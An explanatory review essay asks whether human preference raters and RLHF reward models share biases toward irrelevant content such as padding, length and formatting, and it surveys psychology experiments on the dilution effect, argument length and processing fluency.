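# Do human raters and reward models share biases toward irrelevant content?

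## How human choices become a reward, and what counts as irrelevant content

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's answer to a question a numerical score, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers train reward models on human choices between answers, then use the scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several drafts. The people who make those choices, called raters, have ordinary human biases. Psychologists have shown in experiments that irrelevant material can weaken the effect of good evidence, that people often mistake a longer or smoother text for a better one, and that an entertaining aside can leave a reader understanding less. Reward models also change their scores when somebody adds irrelevant material to an answer.

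The models may have learned the bias from the raters, or raters and models may have it for unrelated reasons. The remedy depends on which is true, because improving annotation, the process of collecting raters' choices, can only remove a bias that comes in through annotation.

### From choices to scores

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) divides it into three stages. First, developers train a language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. People then rank some of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the developers train the language model, called the "policy" at this stage, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

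In the simplest case a rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. A large pile of such records is preference data. Nobody in this process writes down a score. The scores come out of an assumption about how scores and choices relate, the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

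Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The chance never reaches 100%, however large the lead, which allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. These scores are meaningless at first. For each recorded pair, the training procedure calculates the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of that probability. The adjustment scales with one minus the probability, so the model changes most when it gave the rater's choice a low probability.

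The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the fit, so a score of 3 means nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt. A bigger problem is that the data record which answer the rater chose but not why. If the clearer answer in each pair also tends to be longer, a model that scores clarity and a model that scores length will fit the data about equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that many reward functions explain the same preference data and that a larger sample does not solve this problem.

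The last stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. The best possible policy under this rule has a neat form: it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. That can turn a mild preference into a habit. Take two answers half a point apart, which corresponds to raters splitting 62 to 38. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 150 times likelier, relative to the other, than it was before training. (Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy.)

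A simpler way to get scores is to use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, with no scoring layer and no fitting to preference data. Some developers do train such judges on preferences, though, and call them generative reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested models of this type by pasting the prompt and both answers into a template and comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. Whether a model was trained on preferences matters when asking if it inherited a bias from raters. A reward model is trained directly on raters' choices. A judge that is only prompted has at most an indirect link to raters, through the human text it learned from and any RLHF its developers applied earlier, so a bias it shares with people needs a longer explanation.

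### The removal test

Irrelevant content, as the term is used here, is material whose removal would leave an answer as correct and as useful to the person who asked. Take the question "Why does salt melt ice?" and this answer:

> Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers the water's freezing point, so the ice melts at temperatures where it would otherwise stay frozen.

Neither the topic of a sentence nor its truth determines whether it is irrelevant. Suppose the answer also said, "The Titanic sank in April 1912 after it struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic." That is true and loosely about ice, but deleting it would remove nothing that bears on the question. A different sentence about the ship could pass the test. For example, the sea was at about −2 °C that night and still liquid because of its salt, which illustrates the answer fairly well.

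Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical definition related to the removal test. They call a feature of answers spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed. Unlike the removal test, which can be applied to a single answer, their definition concerns a whole population of answers and requires a list of features. The removal test still requires someone to judge what "useful" means for the person asking.

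Text can fail the test in several ways, and a reader may well respond to them differently. Empty padding adds words but no content. For instance, Wu and colleagues appended "and true is true" five times and, separately, a random web address. Off-topic facts, like the Titanic sentence, add information that doesn't bear on the question. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives an example with the question "What is the capital of France?" The approved answer is one short sentence. The answer marked as a violation opens with France's location, history and cuisine before naming Paris.

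Decoration, such as bold type, bulleted lists, emojis and exclamation marks, is the hardest content to classify. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats bold text and exclamation marks as biases separate from each other and from length, and it measures exclamation marks by counting them. A count cannot show whether a given piece of formatting helps. OpenAI wants formatting used judiciously, to help the reader scan. For example, numbering helps a user keep their place in a twelve-step assembly guide, but bullets are unnecessary in a one-sentence answer.

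### Why length is a disputed case

Researchers discuss length more than any other bias, but it fits the removal test worst, because extra words may add a reason, a warning or a worked example. OpenAI wants answers to be thorough and complete, such as a whole email instead of a fragment, but without redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money.

Instructions to raters make similar distinctions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential account of RLHF for chatbots, reproduces guidance that counts "overly long or rambling answers" against helpfulness. Raters who reward padding under such guidance are going against their instructions. The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public preference dataset, make finer distinctions. Annotators tick a box for irrelevant information when they rate correctness,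 consider repetition when they rate coherence, and rate verbosity on a separate scale. They can therefore rate an answer as verbose without ticking any boxes, including the one for irrelevant information.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effects of length and content experimentally. It split an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and civility, and "information mass", measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much unpredictable content the text holds. GPT-4 wrote altered versions of its own answers, and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 judged each against the original. An answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost heavily. But answers with more detail on the topic beat the originals,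 and the originals beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to about 70% on a standard set of 805 instructions.

This is decent evidence that the judge preferred longer answers because of their content. But it covers one LLM judge and no human raters, so it cannot show that people judge the same way. Entropy also counts unpredictable content whether or not anybody needs it, so the Titanic sentence would score well in an answer about salt. Only "desirability" excludes such material, which is close to saying that irrelevant content is bad when the judge finds it bad.

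*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a more useful standard. It uses school mathematics questions with three answers each: a short correct one, a wrong one, and a correct one that a model has inflated to nearly 480 words on average. Length should not affect the score when answers are equally correct, and in particular, wordiness alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. The standard does not require a reward model to ignore length in every case. Lamparth and colleagues take a compatible statistical approach. Length is partly informative about quality, so their definition may class it as relevant.

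A correlation between length and score is therefore weak evidence of bias. A higher score for words that fail the removal test would be stronger evidence. The "no difference" standard may itself be slightly too generous to padding, because reading takes time, so a reward model that scores the Titanic answer slightly lower is arguably correct.

### What each human bias predicts for the salt answer

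A bad answer in the same example might be "Salt gives off heat as it dissolves, and the heat melts the ice." This is wrong because table salt absorbs a little heat when it dissolves. We can give the good answer a hypothetical score of 2 and the bad one 0, then add the Titanic sentence to the end of both.

The dilution effect is the tendency of judgments to become less extreme when information that has no bearing on them joins information that does. It predicts that the good answer will look less good and the bad one less bad, so the gap shrinks. The length heuristic, the habit of treating a longer message as a stronger one, predicts a bonus for both. With invented sizes for the two effects, the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

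| Condition | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap | Chance that the good answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Titanic sentence | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Titanic sentence in both, dilution only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Titanic sentence in both, length bonus only | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

Padding a good answer distinguishes the two biases, because dilution lowers its score and the length heuristic raises it. Both biases raise the score of a padded bad answer, so an experimenter who pads only bad answers cannot tell which one caused the gain. Padding both answers would miss a pure length bonus, since an equal bonus for each cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wu and colleagues mostly alter both answers in the same way and check whether the ranking survives, which is a sensible test of robustness but would also miss such a bonus.

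Processing fluency, the felt ease of reading something, works in the same direction as the length heuristic here if the added sentence is easy to read, as a familiar story about a famous ship probably is. A clumsy aside could have the opposite effect.

Seductive details are interesting but irrelevant additions to a text. Readers of the Titanic version are predicted to find it more interesting but understand less about salt. It is unclear which answer they would then choose. A rater who judges by enjoyment might choose the Titanic version, while one who considers what they learned might not. Preference data usually record one overall choice, without separate judgments of enjoyment and learning.

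Reward models can therefore share one human bias but not another, and even for a single bias, "sharing" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that people and models are biased in the same direction, for example that both prefer the padded salt answer.

A stronger claim is that raters and reward models are biased by the same amount, but the result of testing this depends on how the bias is measured. If 55% of raters prefer the padded version, a reward model that has learned this perfectly gives padding a bonus of 0.2 points, which implies the same 55% probability. But if the bonus is the same everywhere, the model scores the padded version higher in every pair. An experimenter who counts wins would report 100% for the model against 55% for the raters and wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the bias.

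The strongest claim is that a bias has the same cause in raters and reward models. A person may like a longer answer because length suggests effort or knowledge. A reward model could end up with the same preference even if no rater had it, because the longer answers in its training data were better more often and it learned to use length as a sign of quality. There is also little reason to think that a reward model finds an easy sentence pleasant to read. If "same cause" meant the same mental process, the answer would probably be no, even without an experiment. The claim worth testing is that the model has the bias because the raters had it, and would lose it if developers retrained it on choices free of that bias.

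## Experiments in which irrelevant information weakens human judgments

If raters are prone to the dilution effect, the Titanic sentence lowers the good salt answer's score. The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the effect in 1981, in experiments where people made predictions about strangers. In one task, people guessed a student's grade point average (GPA). According to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, people guessed extreme GPAs when they knew only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31. Their guesses were less extreme, sometimes dramatically so, when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

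### The grade-prediction task

Tetlock and Boettger ran a version with 160 undergraduates, who read about a student called Robert. Some learned only his weekly study hours, again 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that his friends think him honest, that he plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he has never dated one person for longer than two months. All were told to predict 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information.

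The researchers measured how far above or below 3.0 each prediction fell. The distance averaged 0.575 with study hours alone and 0.315 with the irrelevant facts added, so predictions for a hard-working Robert dropped from about 3.6 to about 3.3, and those for a lazy one rose from about 2.4 to about 2.7. In a second task, students judged on an 11-point scale how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. The average distance from the midpoint likewise fell, from 2.35 to 1.45.

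None of this would be a bias if the extra facts were relevant to grades, so Tetlock and Boettger screened them first. They kept a fact only if at least 80% of a separate group of students rated it worthless for the prediction. Another group judged the chosen facts uninformative even when taken together. The third and most important check addressed the possibility that a cheerful tennis player might sound like a typical student with typical grades, which would make it sensible to move the prediction towards 3.0. Most raters rejected that reading too. However, all of these checks rest on what students believed, and nobody checked whether facts such as playing tennis actually predict grades.

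Half of the participants expected an interview afterwards about how they had formed their impressions. This made the dilution much worse. When irrelevant facts were added, the distance of their predictions from 3.0 fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so they predicted almost as if they had no useful information. Simple caution can't explain this, because their predictions were as far from 3.0 as the other participants' when they had only the study hours, and farther when the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way (0.78 against 0.67).

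Participants' notes suggest that judgments got worse because people who expected to explain themselves worked hard to find meaning in the useless facts. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness showed he was superficial, which would hurt his grades. Another inferred from the tennis that he had plenty of energy, which would help them. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a similar habit called "sensemaking", in which interviewers can make sense of virtually anything a candidate tells them.

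### Averaging against Bayes' rule

Coloured beads are a better test than grades, because nobody can calculate the right prediction for Robert. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. The draws were white, white, white, red, white, red. After every second bead, participants estimated the probability that the beads were coming from the mostly white box.

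Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It starts with the odds before the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if mostly white) / P(evidence if mostly red)

The odds start at 1 because the two boxes are equally likely. Two white beads have a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.3), or 5.44, which raises the odds to 5.44 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. The next pair, one white and one red, has a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 1, so the correct estimate stays at 84.5% after this pair and after the last one.

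Someone who judges each pair correctly in isolation but combines the pairs by averaging would give the white pair 84.5% and each mixed pair 50%, then average those numbers with a starting impression of 50%. After the first mixed pair, the estimate would be (50 + 84.5 + 50) / 3, or 61.5%.

| Beads so far | Bayes' rule | Averaging | Participants' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 84.5% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
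| Then white, red | 84.5% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Then white, red | 84.5% | 58.6% | 60.6% |

Without any tuning, the averaging rule predicts all three group means to within 2.5 points. That is impressive for such a crude rule, but three means are a weak test, and other rules would fit them about as well.

Averaging also means that weak evidence can hurt a case it supports. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a bank robbery trial. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith do it, and a second saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second witness's testimony should make Smith look slightly guiltier, but people usually think him less likely to be guilty after hearing it. By the same logic, a salt answer with one excellent reason could lose to the original, shorter version once a mediocre reason is added. That would be dilution by *relevant* content, which the removal test does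 not cover.

The averaging rule also implies that an aside weakens a judgment less when it appears among many good points. In the bead task, the rule predicts that a mixed pair lowers the judgment by 5.7 points after one white pair but by only 2.8 points after nine.

People do not always average the evidence they are given. Hotaling and colleagues asked 19 students to match blended faces to one of two family patriarchs, with the top and bottom halves of each face giving evidence of varying strength. When the halves were aligned normally, the students combined them fairly well, and were more accurate with two weak halves than with either one alone. When the researchers shifted the halves apart sideways, adding a weak half to a strong one made the students less accurate than they were with the strong half alone. The researchers favour the explanation that perception combines the halves of a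 normal face automatically, while people have to combine split halves deliberately and do so by something like averaging. Weighing the sentences of an answer is presumably closer to the deliberate process. The effects were small. On average, accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with the stronger half alone for normal faces and 1.9 points lower for split ones.

### Resemblance to a stereotype

Nisbett and colleagues instead explained the effect by resemblance. People have a picture of the sort of student who gets poor grades, and the more closely Robert matches it, the poorer the grades they predict for him. Shared features improve the match, and features that only Robert or the picture has weaken it. Studying 3 hours a week is a large part of the picture but keeping plants isn't in it, so a lazy Robert who keeps plants is a slightly worse match, and people predict grades closer to the average.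 The same happens with a hard-working Robert, because the picture of a brilliant student doesn't include plants either.

Unlike simple averaging, this account predicts that an irrelevant detail that fits the picture should not weaken a judgment and might even strengthen it. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude from two experiments that this is right, and that Nisbett and colleagues found dilution because their details happened to weaken the match with the picture. Albrecht, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *The similarity-updating model of probability judgment and belief revision*, report that researchers have frequently observed irrelevant information strengthening judgments, a result called the "confirmation effect", and offer one model for both this effect and dilution.

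The account explains the bead results less well. A sample that is three-quarters white looks more like a box that is 70% white than an all-white sample does. If the account is taken literally, the first mixed pair should have raised people's estimates, but the estimates fell.

If resemblance also matters when people judge texts, the effect of padding should depend heavily on its kind. Most people don't expect a good chemistry explanation to mention the Titanic, so mentioning it should dilute their judgments. Readers might take a tidy heading or a courteous closing line as a sign of quality, since good answers often have them, even where readers would lose nothing without them.

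### The assumption that everything is relevant

A more charitable explanation is that participants assume, as listeners normally do, that people mention things because they matter. A participant given Robert's dating history reasonably infers that somebody thought it worth including. The participant then looks for its bearing on grades, finds some faint and conflicting hints, and becomes less sure, which is a sensible response if the information is assumed to be relevant. Tetlock and Boettger raised this possibility about their own findings.

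Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested whether dilution occurs because people assume, as they would in conversation, that the information they are given is relevant. Participants judged a product after reading good or bad information about it, and irrelevant information weakened the effect of both. The dilution disappeared when the researchers warned participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant. This is good evidence that the assumption contributes to dilution, but it doesn't quite prove that the assumption is the whole cause, since a warning could also help people who average mechanically to leave out the useless items.

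Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, studied how far people's intention to vote for a candidate followed from their attitude to the candidate's party. Useless personal details weakened the connection more when they were of a kind that is usually informative. This older result is also what we would expect if people search for meaning in the details, since details of that kind give them more to work with. Tetlock and Boettger expected no dilution from facts so remote that nobody could connect them to the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter. The Titanic sentence falls somewhere between the tennis and methane examples, because its mention of ice loosely connects it to the question.

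Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present evidence so that it did not seem to come from the experimenter. They gave 200 people online a summary of a real assault case from Paris and asked how likely it was that the defendant had committed the assault. Some then read that he had threatened the victim over drugs. Others read this and also that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. When the statements had no named source, belief in his guilt rose by 9.3 points on a 100-point scale among those who read only about the threats, and by 4.8 among those who also read about his strides and clothes. When the statements came from witnesses, belief rose by 7.4 points in the first group and fell by 1.4 in the second.

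Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely conversational cause. They quote the psychologist Markus Kemmelmeier, who objected in 2007 that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the other side may be trying to mislead. But people still have reason to assume that courtroom testimony is relevant, because somebody chose to call each witness. Another weakness is that the irrelevant testimony in the witness condition always came from an unreliable person, who may have cast doubt on the whole case. A second study with 100 people varied which witness gave the irrelevant testimony and asked how a jury would react. The irrelevant testimony lowered the estimate from 71.6 to 63.8 when an unreliable witness gave it after a reliable one had described the threats, but it made no clear difference when the witnesses swapped roles.

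A person rating a chatbot's answer may assume that each sentence has a purpose, because the answer reads like one side of a conversation. But rating guidelines may direct the rater's attention to irrelevant material, as the tick box in HelpSteer2 does, somewhat like the warning Igou and Bless gave.

### Perhaps people combine the evidence correctly

A dilution effect is a difference between judgments made with and without irrelevant information. That difference alone does not show which judgment is mistaken, but all of these explanations assume it is the one made with the irrelevant information.

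In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants judged likelihood ratios for simple visual stimuli whose correct ratios were known. As usual, their judgments were weaker when a nondiagnostic feature accompanied the diagnostic one, but these judgments were accurate. They overestimated the diagnostic feature when they saw it alone. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern across five experiments in *A dilution effect without dilution*. The best-performing explanation was that people fill in missing information.

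To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the visible feature favours one category by 3 to 1 and the other feature is hidden. The participant guesses that the hidden feature probably favours the same category, by 1.5 to 1, and so judges the total odds to be 4.5 to 1. When the experimenter reveals that the hidden feature is neutral, the participant drops the guess and gives the correct answer, 3 to 1. The neutral feature has lowered the judged odds by a third and made the judgment more accurate.

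This explanation can't hold everywhere. In Shanteau's bead task, people started with an underestimate, 69.3% when the right answer was 84.5%, and the neutral beads moved them further from it. Still, the explanation makes it harder to call dilution a bias in raters. Somebody who reads one good sentence about salt may assume that its author could have said more good things. If the next sentence is about the Titanic, thinking a bit less of the answer might be a fair correction. AI answers rarely have a known correct score, so an experimenter usually could not tell whether it was.

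### Replications and failures

Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade task with 796 participants in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* and found no evidence of dilution. They preregistered the study, committing to its design and analysis in advance, and varied the facts that participants saw so that the result would not depend on a few particular items.

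This failure is serious because the study should have found even a small effect. If Highhouse and colleagues split their sample evenly, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. The basic comparison in Tetlock and Boettger's grade task, with 20 people in each group, found a gap of about 1.1, which is very large for psychology and which the later study would almost certainly have detected. Either the early studies exaggerated the effect, or it depended on details of the facts, the instructions or the students that differed in the later study. Peters and Rothbart's work makes the choice of facts a plausible explanation, but that is a guess.

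LaBella and Koehler (2004) also failed to find dilution, according to Albertazzi and colleagues, economists whose own experiment is described below. Participants received evidence about urns one piece at a time, revised their estimates as they went, and largely ignored the neutral pieces. Dilution can still occur when evidence is presented in sequence, however. Shanteau's participants also revised their estimates as they went, and their estimates fell after neutral evidence.

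By contrast, McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, found dilution in judgments of moral character across four studies with 2,535 participants in total. Irrelevant details made bad people seem less bad and good people seem less good, although the effect was more robust for bad people. They also ruled out the explanation that the details work by making a wrongdoer seem more human. These samples are large enough to take seriously, so the failure with grades cannot mean that the effect doesn't exist.

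The most carefully controlled recent evidence comes from *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026). In a laboratory in Siena, 379 people estimated which of two possibilities was true over ten rounds, and earned more money for better estimates. One group read a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. A useful clue named one suspect and had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so four clues against one man and none against the other should raise the estimated probability of his guilt from 50% to about 84%. An irrelevant clue described the investigation without naming either suspect. A second group had the same problem, but with coloured balls from an urn. A third group read the theft story, but instead of each irrelevant clue they saw a message saying there was no new information.

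The researchers told participants all the probabilities, including that the irrelevant clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, so these clues should not have changed anyone's estimate. Participants still changed their estimates by an average of 14.2 percentage points in the story version and 10.3 in the urn version, compared with 5.1 when they read that there was nothing new. The last figure is a baseline for how much people move the slider when they have learned nothing.

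After an irrelevant clue, many participants moved straight to 50%, which the researchers call a reset, even from estimates that strongly favoured one suspect. A rule that updates on useful clues and resets on useless ones best described 37% of participants given the story, 22% given the urn and 9% given the "no new information" message. After a reset, people seemed to continue from 50% instead of returning to their earlier estimate. In a simulation based on these habits, the median number of clues needed to reach 95% confidence was 42 with the message and 74 with the irrelevant clues.

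Resets also cast doubt on the averaging explanation. If about a quarter of Shanteau's participants had jumped to 50% after each mixed pair while the rest stayed put, the group means would have fallen in nearly the same way as in the table. A mean that drifts towards 50% may therefore combine a majority who ignore the irrelevant item with a minority who disregard all the earlier evidence. The effect of the story itself is less clear. Resets were more common overall in the story than with the urn, but the difference was not statistically significant at any given balance of evidence. Showing people an irrelevant clue, rather than telling them there was no clue, made a clearer difference.

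On balance, irrelevant information weakens some human judgments, but much less reliably than textbooks describe. The effect seems most likely when people assume the extra information matters, when it conflicts with the impression they have formed, and when they can fall back on an obvious neutral answer, such as a GPA of 3.0 or a probability of 50% in the experiments. Information that fits their impression can instead strengthen the judgment, and a warning can remove the weakening effect entirely.

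These tasks also differ greatly from annotation, in which people judge a text. Most of them ask for a judgment of a person or a probability. A few concern objects. Igou and Bless used a product, and in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, students estimated the prices of diamonds and the fuel economy of cars. Robert's tennis is only information about him, and mentioning it doesn't make him a worse student. The Titanic sentence, however, is part of the answer being judged, so an annotator who marks the answer down for it may be diluting good evidence or may have correctly noticed that the answer wanders off the point.

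## Experiments in which length and ease of reading raise human judgments

The Titanic sentence might also raise a rater's opinion of the salt answer simply by making the answer longer. Psychologists call a rule such as "longer is better" a heuristic, a shortcut that saves the reader from weighing what a text says. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people may learn that length implies strength if the strong arguments they have seen also tended to be long and detailed. A reward model could learn this rule from its training data in much the same way, even if no rater followed it.

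### When more arguments persuade

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, set out an influential theory of when people use such shortcuts. Readers who are both motivated and able to think about a message judge it by its arguments, which the theory calls the central route to persuasion. Readers who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare them to an unprepared student in a multiple-choice exam who reasons about exams in general instead of the question, picking "b" because the last two answers were "c". Most readers fall between the two extremes and rely more on cues as their motivation or ability falls.

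The same two psychologists published the best-known test of how the number of arguments affects persuasion in 1984. They varied whether a message contained three or nine arguments, how good the arguments were, and how much the issue mattered to the reader. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* summarizes the early findings that more arguments seemed to persuade people with little at stake better, while for people with more at stake the effect depended on the quality of the arguments.

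This became standard advice for persuaders, but the evidence for it is thin. According to the description of Radboud University's project *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have hardly replicated the classic study behind the advice. The project, which began in June 2026 and is due to finish in 2029, will run four replications of that study, two of them exact.

Older results don't fill the gap. The study that summed up the early findings also compared nine arguments with three, and made the issue matter to some students by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement made any difference, perhaps because mentioning the exam made everybody read carefully. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found nearly the opposite of the 1984 pattern. Six arguments changed involved readers'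 opinions more than two did, while uninvolved readers responded to the speaker's likability, not the number of arguments.

Evidence is also weak for the related prediction that people who enjoy effortful thinking are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. An early experiment supported it. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a later attempt with 2,365 participants. They found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, by about 0.37 standard deviations, but those who enjoyed thinking did not reliably respond more to the difference. Many other studies confirm that strong arguments persuade involved readers better, but many of them reused Petty and Cacioppo's own materials, according to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002). They are therefore weaker evidence about texts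 in general than their number suggests.

Even a perfect replication of the 1984 study would not test padding, because nine arguments contain more reasons than three. An answer about salt with six extra good reasons would be a better answer.

### The same arguments in twice the words

Wood and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 120 psychology students in Milwaukee. The students listed their beliefs about preserving the environment and what they had done about it, and the researchers used the length of the lists to sort the students by knowledge. A week or two later, each student read one version of an interview in which a biology graduate student made three arguments against preservation. The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak ones relied on people such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The long arguments averaged about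 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83, but both contained essentially the same information.

The students then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale. The table shows how much further they moved towards the speaker's position when the wording was longer, and when the arguments were stronger. Each figure is a difference between simple averages of the group means.

| Student's knowledge of the topic | Longer wording | Stronger arguments |
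|---|---|---|
| Low | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Medium | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| High | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Students who knew little responded to length, while those who knew a lot responded to the strength of the arguments, as the theory predicts. The −0.8 was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that uninformed people prefer weak arguments. But each combination of knowledge, length and argument strength had only 8 to 14 students. Although the effect of length was significant in the low-knowledge group, the three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to length.

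The students also rated how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was, and these ratings may matter more for annotation than the better-known results. The strong arguments scored far higher, and length made no detectable difference. Longer wording made the speaker seem slightly more expert, but judging by the averages, mostly to the well-informed students, whose opinions were not changed by length.

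The least informed students changed their minds more after reading the long version, but they did not rate its arguments as any better. This counts somewhat against the idea that they inferred strength from length. It is also mildly reassuring about professional raters, because their job is closer to rating the message than to forming an opinion about the environment.

Extra material can also make readers suspicious. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that communicators who give more arguments seem more expert but also more intent on persuading.

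### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists have also tested whether processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read, makes people more likely to believe a statement. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some appeared in colours that stood out, such as red and blue, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true at the rate expected by chance, and the clear ones true significantly more often than chance. Since the colours were irrelevant to whether the statements were true, the students seem to have taken legibility as a sign of truth.

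This finding may not hold up. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online studies, one of them preregistered, that also varied the contrast between text and background. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which shows that the contrast made reading easier, but they did not judge them true more often. A meta-analysis that combined the two studies with published ones suggested that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought. *Processing of veracity cues* points out that researchers have studied legibility much less than repetition.

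Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and it is well established that repetition increases belief. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the inflated results that small studies tend to produce, repetition made statements seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than an equally plausible new one about 60% of the time. The effect is about as large as the difference between strong and weak arguments in the replication with 2,365 people. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a cue like repetition can affect judgments about as much as the quality of an argument does.

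But repetition may not work through fluency. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes a rival theory in which people judge a statement by how many connected memories it brings to mind. A repeated statement has more of these connections, which would make it both easier to process and more believable. The experiments also don't show that a chatbot gains by stating its conclusion three times in one answer. In the paper's first experiment, for example, participants sorted statements by topic, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and only then judged whether the statements were true.

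Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues also defends using this cue up to a point, because statements that are coherent, fit what we know and have wide support tend to be easier to process. People go wrong because they are insensitive to where the ease comes from, and so mistake the effect of a readable font for a sign that the claim is coherent. Ease should be a poor guide to the truth of AI answers, because language models are often fluent and convincing even when they are wrong (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

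The same reviewer notes that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mixture of old and new statements than when every statement is old. A rater who compares a smooth answer with a clumsy one is in a similar position. But the online studies of colour tested specifically for an effect of sudden changes in legibility and found none.

People can unlearn the link between ease and truth, at least in a laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, though this was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Screening out susceptible raters may be difficult, because Calio and colleagues found that a person's susceptibility to repetition in one session was a poor predictor of their susceptibility a week or so later. The usual measures were probably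 too unreliable to detect stable differences between people, even if those differences exist.

### Needlessly long words

Many writers seem to believe that difficult prose impresses readers. Rauchway, in *How 'not' To Get An A*, quotes a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, most of whom admitted to making their writing more complex to appear smarter. The poll comes from Oppenheimer (2006), who also tested whether this works. In the first of five studies, he replaced some of the words in graduate school applicants' essays with the longest suitable alternatives in a thesaurus. The more complex versions did not make the applicants seem more intelligent, and if anything made them seem less so.

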